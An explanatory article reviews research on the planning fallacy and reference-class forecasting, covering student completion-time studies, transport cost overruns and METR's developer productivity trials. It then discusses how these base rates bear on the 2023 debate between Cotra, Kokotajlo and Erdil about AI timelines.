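# The planning fallacy and Hofstadter's law in research timelines and AI forecasts

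## Experiments on how people predict their own completion times

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than it does, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in a 1979 paper, and experimenters have since looked for it in student essays, tax returns and Christmas shopping. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. They reason that such a forecast resembles a schedule for a research project, so if projects run late, AI may also reach that level later than forecast. Forecasters disagree about how close the resemblance is. The answer depends partly on what the experiments measured, which is narrower than people often assume.

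### The inside view, the outside view and Hofstadter's law

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department that became the 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of estimating how long something will take. A planner can work from the steps and particular features of the project at hand, or from how long similar projects took. They called these the internal and external approaches. Most people now call them the inside view and the outside view, though many writers have since used "outside view" more broadly, and others have objected. The past cases a planner uses for comparison form a reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class.

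Estimates made from the inside view tend to be too short, even when the planner isn't vain, because many things must all go right. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, no workers strike and the weather is good enough. Each problem is unlikely, but any one of them can cause a delay. With ten independent hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 35%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people have poor intuitions about such combined probabilities. They also doubted that padding would fix the estimates, because a planner who adds a "slippage factor" starts from the original figure and usually doesn't move far enough from it.

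That is close to Hofstadter's law, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which says that a task always takes longer than you expect, even after you allow for the law itself. Hofstadter's example was computer chess. Early on, people guessed that a computer would be world champion in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so anyone who in 1979 expected to wait more than another decade was right. Nobody can use the law as a formula because, taken literally, it would make every estimate infinite. The chess guesses were also about what a whole field would achieve, whereas the planning fallacy is about people predicting their own work.

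Kahneman and Tversky wrote that some questions are essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases to consult. One of their two examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. They thought an expert has only the inside view to rely on for such questions.

### What students predicted and what happened

The 1977 report contained little data on planning beyond a remark about scientists and writers and a citation to one study of engineers' estimates of repair times at power stations. Buehler, Griffin and Ross later ran experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Ontario in the last semester of their honours theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, then for the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and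 the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

| What the student assumed | Mean prediction (days from the call) | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The actual mean was 55.5 days. The averages slightly understate the delay because they cover only the 33 students who finished; four others still hadn't submitted two semesters later. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions ranked the theses well, even though about 70% of the predictions were too early.

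The most quoted numbers come from a 1995 publication by the same team, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* (2007) made familiar to people who write about AI. Students gave dates by which they thought they were 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have finished an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. The last figure is somewhat hard to interpret, because a student who seriously doubts they will ever finish can't honestly give a 99% date, but the first two are still far below the stated probabilities.

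In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) had 81 students describe how they would complete an upcoming assignment. Some described a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic case. The realistic cases implied finishing 1.4 days before the deadline, the best cases 2.4 days before it and the worst cases 0.7 days after it. The realistic cases included half a problem on average, compared with nearly six in the worst cases.

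The difference between realistic and best-case predictions was not statistically significant, but the common claim that the two are the same is too strong. With about 25 students in a group, a one-day gap can easily miss significance, and outside raters did judge the best cases more optimistic. In the thesis study, the best estimates and the best cases were six and a half days apart.

Newby-Clark and colleagues then asked all the students when they would really finish. Those who had just written a worst-case scenario gave about the same date as everyone else. In two further experiments, students wrote several scenarios each, and the more pessimistic ones had no detectable influence on their final predictions, even though those scenarios would have been a better guide to when they would finish.

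A detailed plan doesn't necessarily help either. In another study by Buehler's team, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. The effect depends on the kind of detail, however. Forsyth and Burt (2008) found that people allot more time in total when they estimate each sub-task separately. Koole and van't Spijker (2000) found that people who decided in advance when and where they would work started sooner, were interrupted less and showed less bias.

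Yudkowsky also describes Buehler's work on Japanese students, who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar essays in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

### Why the dates come out early

The Japanese students knew enough to predict accurately but didn't use that knowledge, which fits the idea that planners neglect past cases. Buehler and colleagues found similar evidence when they had 78 students think aloud while predicting their completion times. About 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience of any kind, and 3% were about possible problems.

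Neglect of past experience can't fully explain people's optimistic predictions, because reminding them of it had almost no effect. In a follow-up, 123 students were assigned a computer tutorial. Those who first described their record on similar assignments predicted that they would finish in 5.3 days on average, compared with 5.5 days for a control group. A third group described their record, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits and wrote a plausible story of finishing then. They predicted an average of 7.0 days, which matched the average time they took.

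Perhaps people remember past delays but explain them away. For example, an academic who didn't get weekend work done because the in-laws were staying may reasonably point out that they are away this weekend. The students who finished the tutorial late rated the cause as more temporary and more specific to that task than the punctual students rated the cause of finishing on time. Buehler and colleagues admit that this is weak evidence, because students with steadier lives may both finish on time and be right to credit something stable. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people misremember past tasks as shorter than they were. That may be true for hours of work, but it fits poorly with the results for the Japanese students and for Canadian taxpayers in a 1997 survey, who knew their own record and still posted their returns about a week later than they predicted.

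People might predict early completion times to impress the experimenter. In a 1994 study of everyday tasks, Buehler and colleagues told half the students that the purpose was to check predictions against outcomes. These students' predictions were just as biased as the others'. The students also said they were 70% to 74% sure of their dates, but only about 40% of the projects met them. But Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone (2006) found no optimistic bias when people predicted anonymously, so social pressure may matter more than the 1994 study suggested.

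Most students would blame procrastination for finishing late. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008), an economics paper, combines a mistaken belief about how long a task will take with a tendency to leave most of the work to the end. Procrastination explains the late finish but not the wrong prediction, since a habitual procrastinator could simply predict a late finish. It does suggest that the experiments are mostly about predicting when people will do the work, rather than how long the work takes. The computer tutorial, for example, took roughly an hour, but students took nearly a week to get it done, and their error was almost entirely about when they would do it.

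The deadline had the most influence on when students finished. Students with one week to do the tutorial finished after 4.3 days on average, and students with two weeks finished after 9.1. In the study of everyday tasks, deadlines for academic work correlated at 0.82 with finishing dates but at only 0.23 with predictions. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that using the deadline as the prediction was no more accurate than the students' own forecasts. A record of finishing essays "one day before the deadline" mostly reflects when the essays were due. Scientific discoveries have no due dates, so this kind of base rate has no obvious counterpart for them.

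In a well-known 2002 study, Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people with evenly spaced, imposed deadlines did best on a set of three proofreading tasks. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, ran a preregistered replication with 124 participants and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. This weakens the advice to prevent lateness by imposing milestones, but it doesn't affect the evidence for the planning fallacy itself.

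### How far the results reach

More than one laboratory has found that people underestimate their completion times. *Backward planning*, a later paper on whether planning in reverse yields more realistic dates, lists studies that found this in personal, academic and work-related tasks, and cites reviews from 2010 and 2015. The overrun ratio, which is actual time divided by estimated time, varies too much between studies to provide a standard multiplier. The averages that Buehler and colleagues report give ratios of about 1.6 for the theses, 1.8 for everyday tasks and 1.2 for the tutorial's control group. The thesis figure covers only the time between the telephone call and submission, not the whole project.

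These ratios also exclude work that was never finished. In the study of everyday tasks, students named 175 projects that they meant to complete within a week, and 22 were still unfinished at the end of the semester. In Hyndman and Bisin's experiment, even the group with imposed deadlines completed only 52% of its tasks. Averaging only the finished work makes planners look more accurate than they are, and the distortion is presumably worse in research, where many projects are quietly abandoned.

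People often overestimate the time they need for tasks of a few minutes, according to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's (2012) review of time predictions. Observers also tend to overestimate how long other people will take. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about people in the tutorial's control group and asked when each would finish. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people themselves had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. Nearly half the observers mentioned the person's past record, which almost none of the people doing the task had done, but the observers' predictions were no more accurate.

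Nearly all of this evidence comes from undergraduates doing coursework or chores over days or weeks. They had generally done something similar before and controlled most of what determined when they finished, neither of which is true of people making forecasts about a field of research.

### Yudkowsky's essay and its remedy

Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and founded the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, described these studies in an essay of a few pages, alongside the examples of the Sydney Opera House and Denver's airport. The essay became standard reading on LessWrong. A post on a much-discussed AI forecast linked to it in April 2025, and a reading group was still linking to it in January 2026. It is probably the only account of the experiments that many people who argue about AI timelines have read.

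Yudkowsky recommends the outside view, in which planners ask how long broadly similar projects took and deliberately ignore whatever seems special about their own. Better still, they can ask an experienced outsider. He tells them to accept the answer ("This answer is true. Deal with it.") even though it will sound hideously long.

The data support a weaker claim. Connecting past experience to the tutorial removed the average bias and raised the share of students who finished by their predicted date from 29% to 60%. But the typical error stayed at about two days, because some students now guessed too late instead of too early. Had students simply copied their remembered habits, they would have been much too pessimistic, since they recalled finishing about a day before deadlines but finished the tutorial well ahead of that. Yudkowsky's claim that reality usually turns out somewhat worse than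 the worst case is also poorly supported. In the thesis study, the gap between the worst case and the outcome was not significant, and in the first experiment by Newby-Clark and colleagues, the worst cases were too pessimistic.

Basing predictions on similar past projects stops people from being late on average, but it is less useful for telling which project will be late. Yudkowsky also attached conditions that readers tend to leave out. The method suits personal planning and some small organisational work, won't fix a failure on the scale of Denver's airport, and applies only if you are "doing something broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects."

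## Records of finished projects and the corrections drawn from them

Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006) retells how the team estimated its schedule. Each member wrote down how much longer the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken to finish from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

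Eight years is 3.2 to 5.3 times the team's estimates. The expert had written down an estimate along with everyone else, apparently without thinking of the earlier teams. The expert's later answer gave a longer timeline and a 40% chance of never finishing. This is one story, told by the psychologist whose theory it illustrates, and the expert was relying on memory. Other researchers have since collected such records more carefully.

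### Turning a record into a forecast

Reference-class forecasting turns the question that the expert answered into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the projects are comparable to the new one. The forecaster then compiles a distribution of how far those projects overran their estimates. The planner decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and uses the distribution to find how much to add to the new project's estimate, without having to imagine what will go wrong.

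In 2004, after the Treasury had told officials to correct their estimates for optimism, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi worked out corrections for the UK Department for Transport. They used records of 172 finished road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridge and tunnel projects. The figures below are for construction costs, adjusted for inflation and counted from the decision to build.

| Project type | Mean overrun | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
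|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

A £100 million motorway gets a budget of £115 million if the department accepts even odds of an overrun, and £132 million if it wants to be 80% sure of staying within budget. The mean overruns are higher than the additions for even odds because a few projects with very large overruns raise the average. For IT projects, the guidance gave only a range, from 10% to 200%, with no distribution.

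The first project corrected this way was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected to spend about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingency and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the new percentages to the base cost of £255 million and estimated that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. Arup warned that these figures were probably low because the plans were at an early stage. The line that Edinburgh opened in 2014, three years late, cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is rough because the plans had changed by then, but the correction was in the right direction and much too small.

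### Whether the correction improves forecasts

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used data from real projects to compare reference-class forecasting with the usual alternatives, including simulating the project many times with random variation and extrapolating from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

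The gains can be small. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tried the method on 52 projects and improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. Matching projects on five properties instead of one raised the gain for time from 2.2 points to 6.9. When they also built the spread of past errors into the correction, the forecasts were less accurate than the original ones, by 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suspect this version overcorrected.

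Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, examined 52 projects from an Australian road authority that combined the method with a fixed contingency. The estimates compared well with those from a fixed contingency alone. A third approach, which assigns a range of costs and risks to each component and adds them up by simulation, was more accurate still. This suggests that the details of a project can improve an estimate, but the sample for that approach consisted of water projects rather than roads, so the type of project may explain the difference.

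Choosing a reference class is hard, even for roads. In the studies that Liu and colleagues compiled, the average cost overrun on roads was about 8% across 610 projects, 20% across 167 and 86% across eight. A planner who can choose among these figures can justify very different budgets. For rare projects such as nuclear power plants, a country may never have enough cases to form a class.

Relying on a single similar project can also mislead. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a government organisation that based its time estimate for a software project on a similar one it had just completed. The earlier team had been exceptionally skilled, and the new, more ordinary project ran far over the estimate. The book's rule of thumb is to average the closest case with the typical result for a broader set. If last year's very similar hike took five hours but your usual walking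 speed implies three, the estimate would be four. The closest case deserves more weight only when similar tasks take similar amounts of time.

Changes of scope can also cause overruns. A client who asks for something bigger halfway through will pay more even if the original estimate was perfect. Flyvbjerg and others reply that such changes should be random, so they can't explain why overruns are so much more common than savings. This is true only if projects shrink about as often as they grow, which seems doubtful.

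Some planners also underestimate on purpose. Cities compete for national funds, and Flyvbjerg argues that a city with an honest estimate may lose to one that underestimates. Better forecasting methods won't stop deliberate underestimation, so he also calls for independent reviews and penalties, possibly even criminal ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen agree that deception happens but think there is only weak evidence that it is the main cause of underestimation, at least for estimates of time. They cite 31 large Norwegian road projects that on average cost exactly what was budgeted when work began, but 53% more than the first figures parliament saw.

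That gap could come from lying, but honest estimates can produce one too. If ten painters give unbiased quotes and a homeowner takes the cheapest, that painter has probably underestimated the job. Researchers who start whichever project looks quickest may likewise be picking one they have underestimated. Past overruns already include this effect, so a correction based on them applies to a new project only if that project was chosen in the same way.

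### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has finished ten projects and kept the original estimates. The ratios of actual to estimated time are 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 6.0. The researcher thinks the next project will take three months.

The median ratio of actual to planned time is 1.6, which turns a three-month plan into an estimate of 4.8 months. The mean is higher, at 2.16, mostly because one project took six times as long as planned, and it gives an estimate of about 6.5 months. Eight of the ten projects had a ratio of 2.5 or less, so an estimate of 7.5 months covers 80% of cases.

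The median is the better guess for a single project because it gives the smallest average error, but the mean is better for the total time of several projects. Ten three-month projects planned at 4.8 months each add up to 48 months, but with these ratios they would take about 65. A researcher whose projects finish early as often as late could therefore still be far behind after a few years.

The popular rule of doubling every estimate would give six months here and still be too short in three cases out of ten. Once the project has passed six months, only those three cases are relevant, and their median ratio is 3.5. The table shows how the forecast changes as the work continues.

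| Time already spent | Past projects with a higher ratio | Median total time | Median time still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 months | 8 | 5.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 10.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 7.5 months | 2 | 14.3 months | 6.8 months |

Hofstadter's law is right that a project can keep overrunning even after its deadline is extended. Six months into a project planned for three, the researcher has almost as much time left to go as on the first day, and six weeks later the remaining time has increased. Someone who adds a few weeks after each missed date will probably miss the new dates too.

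Hofstadter's law can't be literally true of a calibrated estimate, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen. Five of the ten past projects would have finished early under a plan set at the median. If a researcher's projects always run past the median estimate, the estimate is too low, and the researcher should raise it until about half of them finish early.

Ten projects are very few, and the last two rows of the table depend on two or three of them. The ratios also apply only while the researcher keeps estimating in the same way. If they start padding their first guess because they remember the record, multiplying by 1.6 corrects for the same optimism twice. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen interviewed software professionals who adjust for their own record in a similar way, including one who raises a gut feeling of 40 hours to 60. They wrote in 2018 that nobody had tested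 whether this works.

### Overruns in software and research

Software has some of the best records. In a thesis on how companies estimate, Moløkken-Østvold (2004) reviewed earlier surveys and found that 60% to 80% of projects took more work than planned, with an average overrun of 30% to 40%. Schedules slipped about as often, but by only 20% to 25% on average. A new survey in Norway gave similar results, except that public-sector projects overran their planned effort by 67%.

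Across all kinds of tasks, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to underestimate time. Small software tasks often took less time than predicted. Estimates were too optimistic for projects of at least 100 hours, but the median overrun was about 20%, much smaller than the overruns in most anecdotes.

Part of even that overrun may come from a misunderstanding about what estimates mean. When software developers were asked what they meant by an estimate they had just given, 37% said it assumed no unexpected problems, 27% said it was the most likely outcome, and only 5% said the work was about equally likely to come in over or under it. Another 22% didn't know. A manager who reads a best case as a median will see overruns even when the developer has made no mistake.

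Research has fewer records of this kind. For *What Took Them So Long?* (2013), Van de Schoot and colleagues asked 333 people with Dutch doctorates how long they had taken. The average was about 60 months, roughly ten more than planned, for an overrun ratio of about 1.2. That is lower than the 1.6 for the honours theses in Waterloo, but those students were predicting only the last stretch of their thesis work. The Dutch figure also leaves out everyone who quit.

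### METR's trial of developers using AI

People can misjudge how long work takes even just after doing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers work on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade the tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

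The developers misjudged the effect of a tool rather than the length of a project, so their error isn't quite the planning fallacy. But it is a reason to distrust records that people reconstruct from memory, including the curriculum expert's.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers needed 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

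Something similar had happened in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial, and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in that trial had been.

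New tools are a problem for anyone who keeps a record of overruns, whether the tools speed up work or slow it down. An overrun ratio from 2023 shows how well someone predicted the time they needed using methods they may have since given up.

### Why research is harder to classify

Flyvbjerg expects his method to help most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. One example is a city's first tram line, since many other cities have built one. Another is a laboratory's first study with a standard instrument. If the laboratory has to invent the instrument, it is much less clear which past projects count as similar, and the result may lie outside anything in the record. Flyvbjerg acknowledges both problems.

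Leaving out abandoned projects can also badly distort a forecast. If the researcher in the invented example had also given up on five projects, only eight of fifteen would have finished within 2.5 times the estimate, and the 7.5-month plan would have a 53% chance of success instead of 80%. It is probably best to forecast the chance of finishing separately from the time it takes, as the curriculum expert in effect did.

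Some projects change their goal before they finish. A team may meet its deadline by settling for an easier question, or miss it because it found a better one. In either case, the ratio of actual to estimated time reveals little about the original plan. Software teams under pressure to meet an estimate similarly cut features or quality. To keep a usable record, researchers need to write down at the start what would count as finished.

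Other delays have little to do with how hard the work is. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published its update for the second quarter of 2026 on 16 August, about six weeks after the quarter ended, and called it "Q2.5". The group blamed the rush to publish two other pieces and the time it took to change its model and document the changes. It published the next update, "Q3.5", on 10 November, again about six weeks after the quarter ended. Someone who had used the first delay to predict the second would have been right to within a week, though two cases are too few to make a good reference class.

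### Planning when the steps may fail

In the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends beginning a project with whatever will reduce the uncertainty fastest, which is often the part most likely to make the project fail. Researchers tend to begin with the easy parts because these give a sense of progress.

Suppose a project needs a routine step that takes three weeks and works 95% of the time, and a risky step that takes one week and works 40% of the time. A researcher who does the routine step first will spend an average of 3.95 weeks before finishing or giving up. Doing the risky step first lowers the average to 2.2 weeks. A successful project takes four weeks in either order, so the better order saves time only by revealing failures sooner. With more steps, the researcher can divide each one's chance of failure by the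 time it takes and start with the highest result.

This order also makes the later estimates easier, because what remains is mostly routine, and some ordinary methods help with routine work. In one comparison that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, estimates were 10% too low on average for software projects that used a checklist of activities and 38% too low for those that didn't. They also recommend starting the work, measuring the pace and extrapolating, and they doubt that many formal models do better. But if the researcher has followed Steinhardt and done the hardest part first, the early pace will probably be slower than the rest, so it makes sense to start measuring after the risky steps.

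## Arguments over applying project base rates to AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. No AI has yet reached the most ambitious levels, so there is no record of how long that takes, and forecasters disagree about whether to use the record of ordinary projects instead. Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed this in part of a three-hour written debate in November 2023, published on LessWrong as *AI Timelines* (2023). Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at the research group Epoch AI. Each had estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Kokotajlo later lengthened his estimate somewhat, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of his co-authors,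 while the other two shortened theirs.

### Steps and trends

Cotra told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense, but she gave it about half the probability he did. She could imagine other scenarios, and she thought his timetable left little room for the delays Hofstadter's law predicts. Erdil thought the same objection applied to Cotra's own dates. Cotra made the original objection, although the host's summary credits it to Erdil.

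Cotra's median timeline is about three times as long as Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's is about three times as long as Cotra's. Overruns on ordinary projects are too small to justify a multiplier that large. The Waterloo theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted, and the typical large software project ran over by about 20%. Cotra and Erdil had other reasons for their dates. Cotra said she had overestimated since 2020 how quickly impressive lab results would turn into economic value, and that the products she had pictured for 2021 arrived in 2023. She also thought AI systems were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and too erratic on unusual inputs.

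Erdil saw a 50% chance that models like Cotra's and Kokotajlo's, which forecast AI mainly from growth in computing power, captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path to such AI and expected a much longer wait. Splitting the probability this way can move a median from Cotra's 13 years to 40 without any belief about overruns. After 13 years, the half that follows Cotra has contributed only 25%, and the other half may have added very little, so the total reaches 50% much later. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 and not 3 or 300, Erdil said he was essentially stating the odds at which he would bet.

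Kokotajlo replied that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, so it applies to forecasts that come mainly from imagining a series of steps. He didn't think it applied to trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series without listing the steps that will produce the result. For example, people don't halve the slope of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in case progress takes longer than expected.

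Experiments on the planning fallacy partly support the distinction between forecasts based on plans and forecasts based on growth trends. Students who thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task mostly described their plans and rarely mentioned problems. Extrapolating a growth curve leaves out far fewer problems, because the slope already reflects past ones, such as the shortages and failed designs that chip-makers had throughout the decades of Moore's law.

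But Kokotajlo based his median on more than a trend. He said he could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, but because things take longer than he expects, he doubled the wait and got 2027. He also said that short timelines seem more prone to the planning fallacy than long ones. He admitted he had fallen for it himself by assuming that at least one lab would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can). He and Cotra agreed that his first guess needed correcting but disagreed about whether he had corrected it enough.

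### Multiplying or adding

Kokotajlo suspected that the others saw Hofstadter's law as a multiplier, whereas he thought of it as more like adding three years. Erdil confirmed that he would multiply, for AI or anything else, unless he had a strong reason specific to the field. Using 2023 as the starting point, the two corrections give these dates:

| Median wait | Wait doubled | Three years added |
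|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Kokotajlo) | 2031 | 2030 |
| 13 years (Cotra) | 2049 | 2039 |
| 40 years (Erdil) | 2103 | 2066 |

The choice hardly matters for a four-year forecast but moves Cotra's date by a decade. (The table is only an illustration, since all three had already made some allowance for delay.)

For a forecast that extends a trend, simple arithmetic can help settle which correction to use. If a quantity grows by regular doublings, then

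time in years = log₂(required growth) ÷ (doublings per year).

Suppose some measure of AI has to grow 1,024-fold, which is ten doublings, and has been doubling twice a year. At that rate, the wait is five years. If it doubles only once a year from now on, the wait is ten years, so an error in the rate multiplies the wait. If the rate is right but the required growth is four times larger, it needs two more doublings, which add one year whether the original wait was five years or fifty.

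Adding isn't always the milder correction, because forecasters can be wrong about the required level by very large factors. Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute (total computation) needed to train such a system was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. If the requirement is a thousand times higher than estimated, compute must double about ten more times, which takes five years at two doublings a year and ten years at one. A difference of that size could account for most or all of the nine years between their medians.

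The level of compute required is probably easier to get wrong than the growth rate, because past growth can be measured but nobody can measure how much compute an ability needs until some system has it. The growth rate can also change. Cotra expected single training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because companies would need new data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up AI research. If the rate behind a 13-year forecast halves after four years, the total wait becomes 22 years, and if it doubles after four years, the wait becomes eight and a half. Adding a few years therefore seems reasonable for short forecasts, but longer ones also need to be multiplied by some factor, possibly less than one.

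Erdil gave one example of a trend forecast that looked too early. He understood, second-hand, that the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If that happened in 2037, which Erdil took to be Cotra's median, the wait would be 49 years instead of 22, an overrun ratio of 2.2. Cotra thought Moravec looked very good, because he had tied progress in AI to computing power when many others hadn't. Both views can be right. One forecast is too few to establish a base rate, but it suggests that forecasts made by extending trends can also be much too early.

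### Choosing the trend and the threshold

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to decide which trend to extend and how far. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists the things he has heard people call outside views and the things he has heard them call inside views. Trend extrapolation is on the outside-view list, trend extrapolation with an argument for why that trend is the right one is on the inside-view list, and Cotra's timelines model is on both.

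Kokotajlo had made choices of this kind himself. In 2020 he considered about half a dozen ways to forecast AI, including surveys of AI scientists and the growth of the world economy, and concluded that most were worse than Cotra's compute-based model. His threshold relied even more on details, which he could not have learned from any historical trend. He thought developers could train a system mostly on short tasks and add a small number of long ones, which would take far less compute than training on long tasks throughout.

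This brings back the inside view, but not necessarily the planning fallacy. Planned timelines are usually too short because they leave out obstacles. Choosing a trend doesn't inherently bias a forecast in one direction, unless people favour whichever trend gives the earliest date. Choosing the threshold is more worrying, because someone imagining what a system needs can forget a requirement just as a planner forgets a step. Erdil similarly said it was quite plausible that everyone was missing something important, even if any particular candidate was unlikely to be it.

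### Surprises in both directions

Kokotajlo has argued that unknown factors are separate from the planning fallacy. Unforeseen obstacles may delay AI, but unforeseen shortcuts may bring it sooner, so people should widen their range of dates in both directions. He thinks many people only move their dates later. Someone who had worked in civil engineering and consumer products replied that surprises in those fields were mostly obstacles, though they agreed that chips and solar panels seemed to be exceptions. Kokotajlo answered that the planning fallacy applies to exactly those projects where surprises are mostly obstacles, and that the fault is in how people forecast them.

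Surprises are more likely to balance out in a forecast that extends a decades-long trend than in one that adds up a list of steps. A lucky break in a three-month step can save at most three months, while a delay has no upper limit. The trend already includes the effects of past shortcuts as well as past obstacles.

Cotra thought that doubt on any point pushed a four-year forecast later, with little room to push it earlier. But some kinds of doubt leave the forecast where it is. Allowing for an error of a factor of two either way, for example, doesn't change a median of four years. Her argument works if Kokotajlo's four years assumed that developers would fix all the weaknesses she had listed on time. When Erdil asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to twenty years, Cotra said that history has many more examples of big, difficult changes across society over twenty years than over four.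 This is an informal base rate, and she didn't list the cases.

The three also looked for where the obstacles might be. Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario in six stages, and each of them said how likely AGI by 2027 would seem as the stages came true. Four points from that exercise show the pattern:

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
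| A general assistant works unattended (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Millions treat AI as a co-worker (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all the research at its developer (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil expected most of the difficulty to lie between a useful co-worker and a system that could do the research alone. He added that his last figure would be much lower if the system could do research but not the other work of running a lab. Forecasters can't use an overrun ratio from road building to locate an obstacle like that, and even those who agree that AI will be late may disagree about which evidence would change their minds.

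### The reference-class problem

Kokotajlo guessed in *Taboo "Outside View"* that only about 20% of uses of the phrase "outside view" still involved a reference class. People also used the phrase for deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and dismissing a claim because it sounded like science fiction. He thought these could all be useful, but that calling them the "outside view" gave them credibility based on studies of reference-class forecasting. He therefore asked people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

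One of his examples was a person who doubles their AI timeline because things generally take longer than people expect, then admits that they should look for data. He called this bias correction. The person chooses the size of the adjustment by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. Two years later, he made the same sort of correction when he doubled his own timeline, moving it from 2025 to 2027.

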